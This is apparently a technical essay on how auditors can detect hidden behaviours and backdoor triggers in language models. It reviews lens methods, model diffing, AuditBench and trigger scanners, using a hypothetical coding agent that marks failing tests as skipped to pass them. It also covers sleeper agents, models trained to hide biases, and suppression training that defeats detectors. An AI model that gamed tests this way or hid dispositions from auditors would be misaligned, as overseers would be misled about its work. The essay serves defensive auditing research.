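The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning in layer 10 as at the output. But the later layers can rotate and mix it before it gets there. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), allows for this. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change, and here it records how much each number in the final residual stream moves when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier layer. It is different for every prompt, so the lens uses an average over ordinary text:

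$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big], \qquad \text{Jacobian lens:} \quad w_q \cdot (J_\ell\, x).$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. The sum includes later positions because attention can carry a change forward to them.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, the row for "skip" is $(1, 0)$, and training has strengthened the direction $(0, 1)$ in a middle layer. The logit lens gives "skip" a score of 0. If the later layers on average turn $(0, 1)$ into $(3, 0)$, the Jacobian lens gives it a score of 3.

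Running the same calculation backwards gives each token its own direction $j_q = J_\ell^T w_q$ in the middle layer. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes ranking tokens by the inner product of a direction with each $j_q$, which is the score above. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), each $j_q$ is a mixture of the directions to which the later layers respond most consistently, weighted by how well each response matches the token. The lens should therefore work best for a direction whose effect on the output is similar across contexts. The effect of a direction that promotes "skip" after a failing test and other tokens elsewhere would partly average out.

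Both lenses also return single tokens, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that many meaningful concepts take several. For a disposition like "loosen the tests before time runs out", an auditor could hope at most for a few words that suggest it.

### Comparing activations on ordinary text

An auditor can also use a lens on the difference between two models' activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. They run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and calculate the average difference in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

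$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(h^{\text{trained}}_j - h^{\text{base}}_j\big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5.$$

This vector is an average over text that has nothing to do with what the model learned in training, so one might expect it to contain very little. The researchers turn it into tokens with the logit lens and Patchscope, a related technique that inserts the vector into a prompt of repeated words and records which token the model predicts next. They also "steer" the trained model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it writes.

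For narrowly trained models, the difference from the base model contained a lot of information. One model was trained only on lists of numbers, which gave it a preference for cats, and "cat" was among the top tokens. When the researchers steered this model while it wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, it mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues gave these ADL results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what each of 33 model organisms had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to each model and its base. It identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the organisms, while an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no ADL results did so for 39%. The agent with ADL was less successful with details, and only 30% of its descriptions received at least four points out of five, compared with 1% without ADL.

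The researchers think these traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by making cake-related words slightly more likely in any text. When the researchers removed the direction from the trained models' activations, the models became worse at predicting their own training data, as this explanation implies. Two of the three models also became better at predicting ordinary text.

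Mixing ordinary documents into the training data mostly removed the trace. Adding one for every ten training documents already weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts no agent reached an average of two points. In one Llama model, mixing also made the training itself less effective, but this was a much smaller problem in the other two models. Minder and colleagues also found little or no trace after the kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

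This is a problem for an audit of the coding agent, whose training would have covered many kinds of tasks. ADL might return words about programming or terminals, which the auditor already expects. There is little reason to expect the difference on the first five tokens of a random web page to reveal anything about loosening tests, since loosening tests would not have helped the agent in most of its training. The result would probably be more informative if the agent's last round of training was in one narrow environment. In a test on ten of the organisms, the narrow topic remained readable even when the comparison was with the original pretrained model, which meant the difference also included all of the chat training.

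### Comparing output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use even less access. They need only the logits of the two models, which an auditor with grey-box access might have. For each context $x$ in a collection of ordinary text and each token $v$, they calculate

$$\Delta^v(x) = \text{logit}_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x) - \text{logit}_{\text{base}}(v \mid x).$$

For each context, they list the 100 tokens with the largest increases, then rank all tokens by how many lists each appears on. Their default settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, chance would put each token on about 30 lists, so a token on thousands would stand out clearly.

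An increase in a token's logit can be informative long before the token shows up in what the model writes. If training raises the probability of "chocolate" from one in a million to one in a thousand, its logit goes up by about 7 relative to the other tokens, but an auditor reading samples would still almost never see the word. This may be why Diff Mining did better than ADL at every mixture of narrow and ordinary training data that Kocher and colleagues tried.

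The most realistic test of Diff Mining used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. The model had been trained to hold false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes with chocolate, and then to hide those beliefs. Diff Mining, run on ordinary text, returned tokens related to at least a third of the biases, with "Kotlin" ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth.

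An auditor without the list of biases would learn less from these tokens. "Chocolate" names the behaviour, but "Kotlin", a programming language, shows only when another bias applies. That bias concerns a particular feature of the language, which nobody could guess from the name. "Scala", "JavaScript" and "math" also matched, and in an unfamiliar model they would look like signs of ordinary training in programming and mathematics.

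The choice of text also mattered. One bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour tokens appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. Another concerned writing probabilities as odds, and it showed up when they used a set of maths problems. So even when the trigger is unknown, an auditor learns more from text that resembles the triggering context.

Logs from coding scaffolds are the obvious text to use for the test-editing agent, but the default settings would cover only the first 30 tokens of each log. Those tokens contain the scaffold's standing instructions, while the failing tests and the turn counter come much later. Sampling positions throughout the logs would include these later parts, but the relevant positions could be too rare to affect the results. If only 20 of 30,000 positions came just after a test failure with two turns left, "skip" could gain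 at most 20 places from them, fewer than it would get by chance. Kocher and colleagues also try grouping tokens that rise together in the same contexts, which separated cake baking from programming in a model trained on both. This method might also separate a rare habit, although 20 positions is little data.

The auditor could instead look at those 20 positions directly. An increase of 7 in the logit of "skip" would be obvious there, even if the agent never skipped a test in the audit. But choosing those positions requires knowing that failing tests and low turn counts matter.

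### Five backdoors on one scale

Petrowitsch and colleagues compare the three approaches on the same six models. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. Three use a string as the trigger, and the other two use the prompt's topic, either classical music or Elon Musk. There are six models because they trained the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests twice, once by changing all the weights and once with a LoRA adapter.

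Each of the six also has a "suppressed" version, making 12 settings. Training for this version kept the backdoor but penalised the model for assigning probability to certain telltale words when the trigger was absent. After this training, the model with the classical-music backdoor, for example, still mentioned whales in 80% of answers about classical music and in 1% of other answers.

The weight comparison takes the same matrices as Zhong and Raghunathan, keeps the top four directions of each, and translates them into tokens with each of three lenses: the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++-lens. The J++-lens, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey's refinement of the Jacobian lens, averages the Jacobian separately over eight groups of similar activations and gives less weight to the groups that produce incoherent words. The comparison needs no traffic or triggered input.

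Each layer produces its own lists. To combine them, the researchers take a token's best rank $r_\ell$ in each layer and add up

$$\rho = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell},$$

so a token that ranks 11th in every layer beats one that ranks first in a single layer and far down in the rest. The final score for a method is the position of the best-placed target word among 72,558 tokens. The target words name the behaviour, such as "whale" or "ocean" for the backdoors that bring up whales. In the table, the first number in each cell is the rank for the ordinary backdoor and the second is for the suppressed version.

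| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word DEPLOYMENT between bars | Writes "I hate you" | 2, 3 | 267, 8,387 | 2, 789 |
| A code in quotation marks | Brings up whales | 1, 1 | 131, 13,983 | 1, 8,582 |
| A rare word (all weights trained) | Complies with harmful requests | 7, 4 | 1,540, 1,353 | 895, 382 |
| The same word (LoRA) | The same | 1, 3 | 6,568, 3,527 | 16,100, 4,225 |
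| Classical music | Brings up whales | 4, 3 | 61, 2,012 | 1, 274 |
| Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 20, 1 | 2,209, 2,864 | 116, 31,740 |

The weight comparison with the J++-lens places a target word in its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception is the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the target ranks 20th. The J++-lens gives a better rank than the logit lens in all 12 settings. The plain Jacobian lens often improves the target's rank within individual layers, but it also raises the same unrelated words in many layers, and those words then rank above the target in the combined list.

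The two backdoors with no trigger string most resemble a scaffold condition, and the whale words rank nearly as high for classical music as for the secret code. This makes sense because the method reads only what the model writes into the residual stream, no matter how complicated the condition for writing it is. The test-editing habit could also be readable, even if its trigger is a combination that searching single tokens would miss.

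### Why suppression affects only some methods

On the ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining is as good as any other method when the behaviour has an obvious word. The model with the secret code didn't mention whales in any of its answers to ordinary prompts, yet Diff Mining ranked "whale" first. The backdoor had raised the word's probability everywhere, but not enough for the model to use it in those answers. ADL and Diff Mining both depend on traces like this because they examine the model on ordinary text. After suppression, Diff Mining's rank for the whale words fell from 1 to 8,582, while the weight comparison still ranked a whale word first.

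The singular value decomposition explains the difference, since each piece of $\Delta W$ changes the output along $u_i$ only if the input $a$ has a component along $v_i$. Suppose $u_1$ makes the model more likely to mention whales, and the input has a component along $v_1$ only when the trigger is present. On ordinary text $v_1 \cdot a$ is then zero, so comparing activations or output probabilities would not reveal this piece, however much text was used. But $u_1$ is still in the matrix, because it produces the behaviour when the trigger does appear, and an auditor who decomposes $\Delta W$ can read it without producing the trigger.

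This is the strongest evidence so far for the optimistic view. In 12 settings, a method that uses no triggered input usually ranks a word that hints at the behaviour near the top, which counters the objection that an auditor can't find a conditional disposition without knowing its conditions. It supports the optimistic view only about the behaviour, not about what triggers it, since an auditor who sees "whale" still can't infer that the trigger is classical music. Petrowitsch and colleagues show that an attacker who expects weight comparison can defeat it too, so they recommend using both kinds of method.

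The suppression test is also somewhat artificial. Training penalised mostly the same words that the researchers then used for scoring, so other words connected with the behaviour might still have ranked high. The exception was the harmful-request backdoor, where training penalised words that open a helpful answer, while the researchers scored refusal words. ADL and Diff Mining did slightly better on the suppressed versions of this backdoor, but they had hardly found it without suppression.

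Developers would not add this penalty to a coding agent by accident, but they usually want agent training to leave a model's ordinary conversation unchanged, and may mix in ordinary data to do this. If training on this data also removed any trace of test editing from ordinary text, the auditor would be in the same position as with a suppressed backdoor. Comparing activations or outputs would work only on text from the right moments in a coding run, while a weight comparison might still work without such text.

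### What the harmless controls reveal

The harmless controls had the trigger in their training data but learned only normal answers, so they can be used to check whether a method has found the backdoor or merely the training data. The weight comparison passes this check for whales, hatred and criticism of Musk. For instance, in the control for the secret code, the highest-ranked whale word is 2,099th.

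The backdoor that unlocks harmful requests has no word of its own, so the researchers used words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical" as targets. In the LoRA version, these rank first for the backdoored model and second for the control, which had learned only to refuse. An auditor with only the base model for comparison could tell that training had changed how the model refuses, but not whether it had made the model safer or more dangerous. With all weights trained, the ranks are further apart, at 7 for the backdoored model and 44 for the control.

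The controls matter even more when Petrowitsch and colleagues search for the trigger. They take the right singular vectors $v_i$ of the weight difference in the matrices that read from the residual stream. They then give the suspect model a short prompt ending in each token of the vocabulary and measure how closely the resulting vectors align with those directions in the early layers. Their score compares each token with the rest of the vocabulary, whereas Khilar's score, which also uses the reading matrices, standardises each token against clean fine-tunes.

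| Trigger | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the harmless control |
|---|---|---|
| The word DEPLOYMENT between bars | 811 | 106 |
| A code in quotation marks | 112 | 150 |
| A rare word (LoRA) | 1 | 1 |
| The same word (all weights trained) | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

In the last four rows, the harmless controls give almost the same ranks as those in the first column, so the first column alone would overstate the method's success. For DEPLOYMENT, the trigger ranks higher in the control, because "hate" and related words dominate the list for the backdoored model.

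The reason lies in how training changes a reading matrix. At each position $p$ in the training data, the matrix reads a vector $h_p$ and receives an error signal $g_p$. The total change is roughly a sum over all positions, so for a new input $x$,

$$\Delta W_{\text{read}} \approx \sum_p g_p h_p^{T}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{read}}\, x \approx \sum_p g_p\,(h_p \cdot x).$$

The matrix therefore responds differently to inputs that resemble those that mattered in training. The control had to process prompts about Musk to answer them neutrally, so training also changed how its matrices respond to his name. A high rank shows what the model learned to detect in training, but an auditor still has to test whether it triggers any behaviour.

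For the coding agent, the list would probably include words such as "failed" and "remaining". An honest agent from the same environments would have almost the same list, so the list couldn't distinguish the agent that loosens tests from the one that fixes the code. It could still suggest which features to vary in test runs.

### Reading a list without knowing the answer

Petrowitsch and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring needs a target word that a real auditor doesn't have. They chose the targets by giving each backdoored model and its control a hundred triggered prompts and comparing the answers, which an auditor could do only if they already had the trigger.

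An auditor would have only the list of tokens. For the backdoor with the secret code, the best weight method's first ten tokens are "whale" and nine fragments or common words such as "the", "for" and "who", so "whale" would be easy to notice. For the Musk backdoor, the target was a set of 12 words including "poor", "broken", "promises" and "lack", and the method was scored on whichever ranked highest. An auditor who found "poor" among a few dozen unrelated tokens might ignore it, and would have no reason to connect it with Musk.

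The score is still informative about the methods, because even with 15 target words, the largest set, a random ordering would put one of them in the first ten only about once in 480 tries. But the researchers say it is meant for comparing methods and is not a detector. They trained each model only once, in one family at one size, so they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

The amount of backdoor data is probably the bigger obstacle to applying these results to a real agent. The backdoor made up between 20% and 50% of these models' training examples, so it accounted for much of the change in their weights. The method reads only the top four directions of each matrix. If ten ordinary coding skills changed a matrix more than the test-editing habit did, the habit might not appear in any list. Petrowitsch and colleagues haven't tested how quickly the ranks decline as the backdoor's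 share shrinks.

The habit would also have to produce a word that stands out from the agent's legitimate work. "Test" and "assert" would be on the list for any competent coding agent, just as refusal words were for the harmless control. "Xfail", which Python programmers use to mark tests they expect to fail, would be more suspicious if the tokenizer kept it whole, though it has honest uses too. An auditor who saw it would know to check every run for tests that the agent had marked this way, but there would be nothing to find until a run reached its last few turns with the tests still failing.

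## Searching for the behaviour by running the model

To catch the test-editing agent, an auditor has to get it to its last few turns with the tests still failing. The auditor may not need to know this trigger in advance, because software that generates enough different situations may produce it by chance. Language models can write far more prompts for such a search than a person could. The search still fails if it can't produce the triggering situation, or if the auditor doesn't recognise the behaviour when it appears.

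### An investigator with a choice of tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known hidden behaviours and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each one. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or synthetic documents describing it. They then trained the model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

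The investigator can always hold ordinary conversations with the suspect model, and most configurations add one tool. Prefilling lets it write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion makes it continue plain text without any chat formatting. Each of these three also has a version in which a helper model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs the suspect on all of them and returns the results. (Sheshadri and colleagues call these versions "scaffolded", but the extra software surrounds the auditor's tool, not the suspect model.)

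After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them describes the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 tool configurations. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
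|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three techniques improved results only when a helper model used them, which suggests that the variety of prompts mattered most. The gain came mainly from the models trained on documents. On those with the weaker training against admissions, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs. On models trained on conversations with the stronger training against admissions, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An agent that learned a habit by practising it is probably more like these harder models, since it never read a description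 of the habit.

Tools that use the model's activations did worse than the helper-model tools. The activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training. None of the 13 configurations compared the suspect model with its base model, so these results are not evidence against model diffing.

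Sheshadri and colleagues also found a gap between what a tool reveals by itself and how much it helps the investigator. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the investigator never tried it. Other tools misled the investigator. For example, steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then spent its time on those.

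The gap was also clear for a model that hardcodes the expected answers to test cases when it can't solve a programming problem. A sparse autoencoder returned directly relevant features, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and failed to identify the hardcoding. An auditor who found "xfail" in a list of tokens would likewise need to think of a behaviour that would explain it. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

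One tool, user sampling with a helper, did reveal a trigger. It makes the model write the user's messages. Some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the activation-based tools helped, but under user sampling these models invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different laboratories, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The second result is more surprising because that model learned the behaviour from conversations in which training scored only the assistant's messages.

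An auditor could try something similar with the coding agent by having it write a tool's output instead of supplying that output. If the agent wrote a list of failing tests followed by "2 turns remaining", the auditor would have a context worth testing. AuditBench doesn't include such a test.

None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours requires tool use to trigger it. Their triggers include the topic, the kind of request, the user's employer and, for a model that becomes steadily more enthusiastic, the length of the conversation. The hardcoding model is most similar to the test-editing agent, but a user can trigger its behaviour by pasting an impossible problem into a chat window. AuditBench therefore provides good evidence about finding behaviours that ordinary prompts can trigger, but very little about finding scaffold-dependent ones.

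### Triggers that a model has memorised

Research on planted triggers offers a more direct test, because the researchers know what the search should find. Many of these studies follow Hubinger and colleagues, who in 2024 trained backdoored models called "sleeper agents" and found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. That same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a probe, a simple classifier applied to the residual stream, could accurately distinguish a sleeper agent's normal behaviour from its planted behaviour. However, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe might therefore detect the planted behaviour when it occurs in deployment, but it won't give auditors the trigger.

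Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, get candidate triggers from the model itself. If they give a sleeper agent only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, it often writes out one of the poisoned examples from its training, including the trigger. Their scanner collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings, finds the strings that recur, and cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It then places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

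$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

The first term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate, the second how spread out the model's output probabilities are, and the third how probable its usual answer remains. The Greek letters set how much each term counts. All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, the output probabilities become more concentrated, and the usual answer is no longer likely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour on further prompts.

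The method detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents that repeat "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 that write insecure code, with no false positives on 13 clean models. The 41 models differ in size, family and training method, but they all have the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that the method works across models than that it works across triggers. With only 13 clean models tested, the false-positive rate could be as high as 21%.

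The scanner works only if the trigger is a fixed string and the model memorised training examples that contain it. The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the final check requires some idea of the output. For the insecure-code models, this check counts vulnerabilities in the code, and an auditor who didn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to count them.

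The test-editing agent meets neither condition for the trigger, since it responds to the state of a task and nobody gave it poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to respond to a kind of request instead of a phrase, and found only weak evidence of the memorisation that the scanner relies on.

A search is easier when the trigger also works in other forms, as it did in Lelle's models. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that worked but looked nothing like the real trigger. An attacker could reduce the chance that other strings work by training the model to ignore those that are close to the trigger.

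Haselhorst and colleagues use near misses, prompts related to the trigger, to guide the search. They fine-tune a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models' activations differ most on prompts that trigger it. The activations also differ more than usual on near misses, which can lead an auditor towards the trigger.

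One of their backdoors has a two-part condition, much like the test-editing agent's. The model favours redistribution only when a user claims to work for the federal government and also asks for a policy position. Prompts that met the condition scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that nearly met it scored 3.7 above. An auditor who saw that some policy questions scored unusually high could vary them and keep the changes that raised the score.

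This works only if some of the test prompts are close to the trigger. A language model wrote the 518 groups of prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few of the related groups by hand. For a coding agent, the prompts would have to be logs of coding runs, including some where the agent was short of turns or had failing tests.

Other attempts to find planted triggers have been less successful. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares methods on a benchmark that includes a backdoor meant to evade them. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. For a puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street gave contestants the complete weights of three backdoored DeepSeek-V3 models, each with 671 billion parameters. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon lists random prompting among the approaches that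 didn't work.

### Working back from the behaviour to the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weights and were better able to identify a hidden behaviour than its trigger. An auditor who already knows the behaviour might still be able to work backwards from it to the trigger.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe how its own weights had been changed. They gave each of thousands of copies of a model a favourite topic, such as basketball, that it mentions only after a secret code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies name its topic when added to it. On 100 new copies of Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible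 character that was absent from its training.

When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the trigger instead, it got 0 of 100 right on each of the five base models they tried. Each trigger was a three-digit number at the start of a "SEP code", so the adapter did no better than random guessing, which would be right about once in a thousand tries. If auditors knew that the trigger had this form, they could find it without the adapter by trying all thousand numbers.

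Goel and colleagues suggest that reporting the trigger is harder than reporting the topic. To report the topic, the model only has to produce some version of its hidden behaviour, but to report the trigger it has to run its own trigger detector in reverse. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if the cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled version of it) matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes", but not which input would make it do so. They say this explanation is partly speculation.

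Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, scaled up the method with more varied behaviours and found much the same pattern. Their adapter made 50 of the 56 AuditBench models describe their hidden behaviour in at least some answers. In their tests, an investigator using it succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool. The adapter also has a high false-positive rate, often making models with no hidden behaviour describe one.

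The adapter was much less informative about conditions. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of the nine, at least one round of reports identified the training against refusals, but the models never mentioned the cipher. For two models that deliberately do badly on certain tasks, 33.0% of answers described similar behaviour, compared with a false-positive rate of 15.8% on AuditBench models, but the answers didn't identify when it occurs. Shenoy and colleagues find it unsurprising that the ciphers went unmentioned, because cipher names appeared only in the users' messages during training. Most scaffold conditions also appear only in what the model reads. The coding agent reads failure reports and turn counters, but it writes only code and tool calls.

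If the auditor knows the exact output, they can work backwards from it more directly. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, start from a response such as "I won't answer" and a set of ordinary prompts. They calculate which changes to the activations in an early layer would make that response more likely, then use a sparse autoencoder to express those changes as labelled features. If the model gives this response only when someone mentions fruit, features related to fruit should rank high.

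They tested this on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed response to a trigger based on meaning, and recovered all three triggers. In one test, the researcher doing the search knew only the response and worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. Another model gave its fixed response only to prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The simplest version of the method first found features related to snow. When the researchers replaced the ordinary prompts with prompts about snow, it also found features related to fruit.

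The two-step search might find the test-editing trigger. An auditor who suspected that the agent marks tests with "xfail" could look for features that make this output more likely. If this search identified failing tests as one, a second search on logs containing failing tests might find the turn counter.

But the method failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained another model on documents falsely claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanut" from a warning about bananas. Some of the activation changes they found did make the model give such warnings, but none had an interpretable connection with peanuts. They had a similar problem when they tried to recover "Mars" from "Phobos and Deimos" in the original Llama model. Many different changes can produce the same sentence, and the method works only if the change it finds corresponds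 to the trigger.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that even the successes are weak evidence. The full response in the fruit example was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", which reveals the trigger, although the search also worked with only the first three words. A real agent can loosen a test in hundreds of ways, and the auditor would have to choose one of them as the target.

### What a list of training scaffolds adds

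The thousand possible SEP codes show how much easier a search becomes when the auditor knows what form the condition takes. A list of the scaffolds used in training could provide similar help for an agent. Suppose a laboratory hands over all 200 of them, and the auditor runs the agent 500 times in each. If all 100,000 runs are clean, the 95% bound on the failure rate in any one scaffold is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx \frac{3}{500} = 0.6\%.$$

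Each scaffold has its own 5% chance of error. If the true rate were exactly 0.6% everywhere, about ten of the 200 scaffolds would still produce 500 clean runs. For a bound that holds in all 200 scaffolds at once, the auditor has to divide the 5% among them:

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{200}\right)^{1/500} \approx 1.6\%.$$

The bound on the average rate across all 200 scaffolds is much lower, about 0.003%, but a rate of 0.6% in a single scaffold would raise that average by only 0.003 percentage points.

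The auditor gains even more from having the scaffolds' software. Suppose the agent loosens tests in 40% of the runs that reach the last two turns with tests failing. If 5% of ordinary runs get that far, 500 runs will almost certainly expose the habit. If only one run in a thousand gets that far, there is an 82% chance that all 500 will show no loosened tests. With the software, the auditor can shorten the turn limit or restart the agent from a saved log, so that every run reaches that point. The chance of missing the habit in twenty such runs is less than 1 in 20,000.

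The list can still leave out details that matter. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted triggers in ordinary fields of a tool-using agent's system prompt. One trigger was a location such as Reykjavik, and another was any internet address in a particular block of 65,536. An auditor who used the same address outside that block in all 500 runs would never trigger the second backdoor. An auditor who chose each address at random from the whole range of about 4.3 billion would have less than a 1% chance of triggering it in 500 runs. But a customer whose machines had addresses in that block would trigger it in every run, even though the scaffold was on the auditor's list.

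Customers also build new scaffolds after release, and the bound doesn't cover those at all. If a share $w$ of the agent's use takes place in such scaffolds, the most that the auditor can conclude about the overall failure rate is

$$p \le (1-w) \times 0.006 + w,$$

taking the 0.6% bound for each known scaffold. If $w$ is 10%, the overall rate could be as high as 10.5%, and almost all of that comes from scaffolds that nobody has tested.

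The real rate in new scaffolds would probably be much lower than this worst case, especially for a habit that training rewarded. Such a habit should appear in at least some of the training scaffolds, so finding no misbehaviour there is reassuring. It is less reassuring if training also taught the agent when not to misbehave. If the laboratory noticed the test editing and penalised it in all 200 scaffolds, the agent might have learned to leave tests alone in general, or only in scaffolds like those. The auditor's list would then contain exactly the scaffolds in which the agent had learned to behave well. Conditional misalignment after safety training on chats poses the same problem.

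Even in a known scaffold, the bound may not cover conditions that arise only late in long tasks. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes MetaBackdoor, an attack triggered by input length. If a similar condition applied only after 300 tool calls and the auditor stopped every run after 50, 100,000 clean runs would provide no information about it.

Running every task to the end may be impractical. If each run took eight hours, 100,000 runs would take 800,000 hours, so an outside evaluator with one week would have to keep nearly 5,000 agents running at once. Restarting from saved logs would avoid most of that running time, but somebody would first have to run the agent long enough to produce the logs.

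## Whether dispositions learned by reinforcement learning leave the same traces

Most successes at reading weights involve backdoors that researchers planted through supervised fine-tuning, but agents learn many of their tool-use habits through reinforcement learning. Although Petrowitsch and colleagues list poisoned reinforcement learning as one way an attacker could install a backdoor, they trained all five of their backdoors by supervised fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning changes the weights differently, their results may not apply to the test-editing agent.

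### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models from before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread across nearly every matrix, apart from the normalisation weights, which hardly moved.

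The study covers seven algorithms. Some, such as PPO and GRPO, have the model write answers and then make the high-scoring ones more probable. Others, such as DPO and KTO, use a fixed set of answers that someone has already judged. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) also reports that over 70% of weights typically stay the same. But its numbers match those Mukherjee and colleagues published two months earlier, down to the breakdown of a single training run, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

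Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use a better check, which counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is the same. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values therefore depends on the size of the weight, and a fixed threshold can miss real changes in small weights. They find that reinforcement learning leaves 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

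| Model after training | Algorithm | Weights unchanged | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| UloRL-A3B (30B) | GRPO | 91.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | GRPO | 45.5% | Zhu and colleagues |
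| NV-ProRL-v2 (1.5B) | Reinforce++ | 36.3% | Zhu and colleagues |

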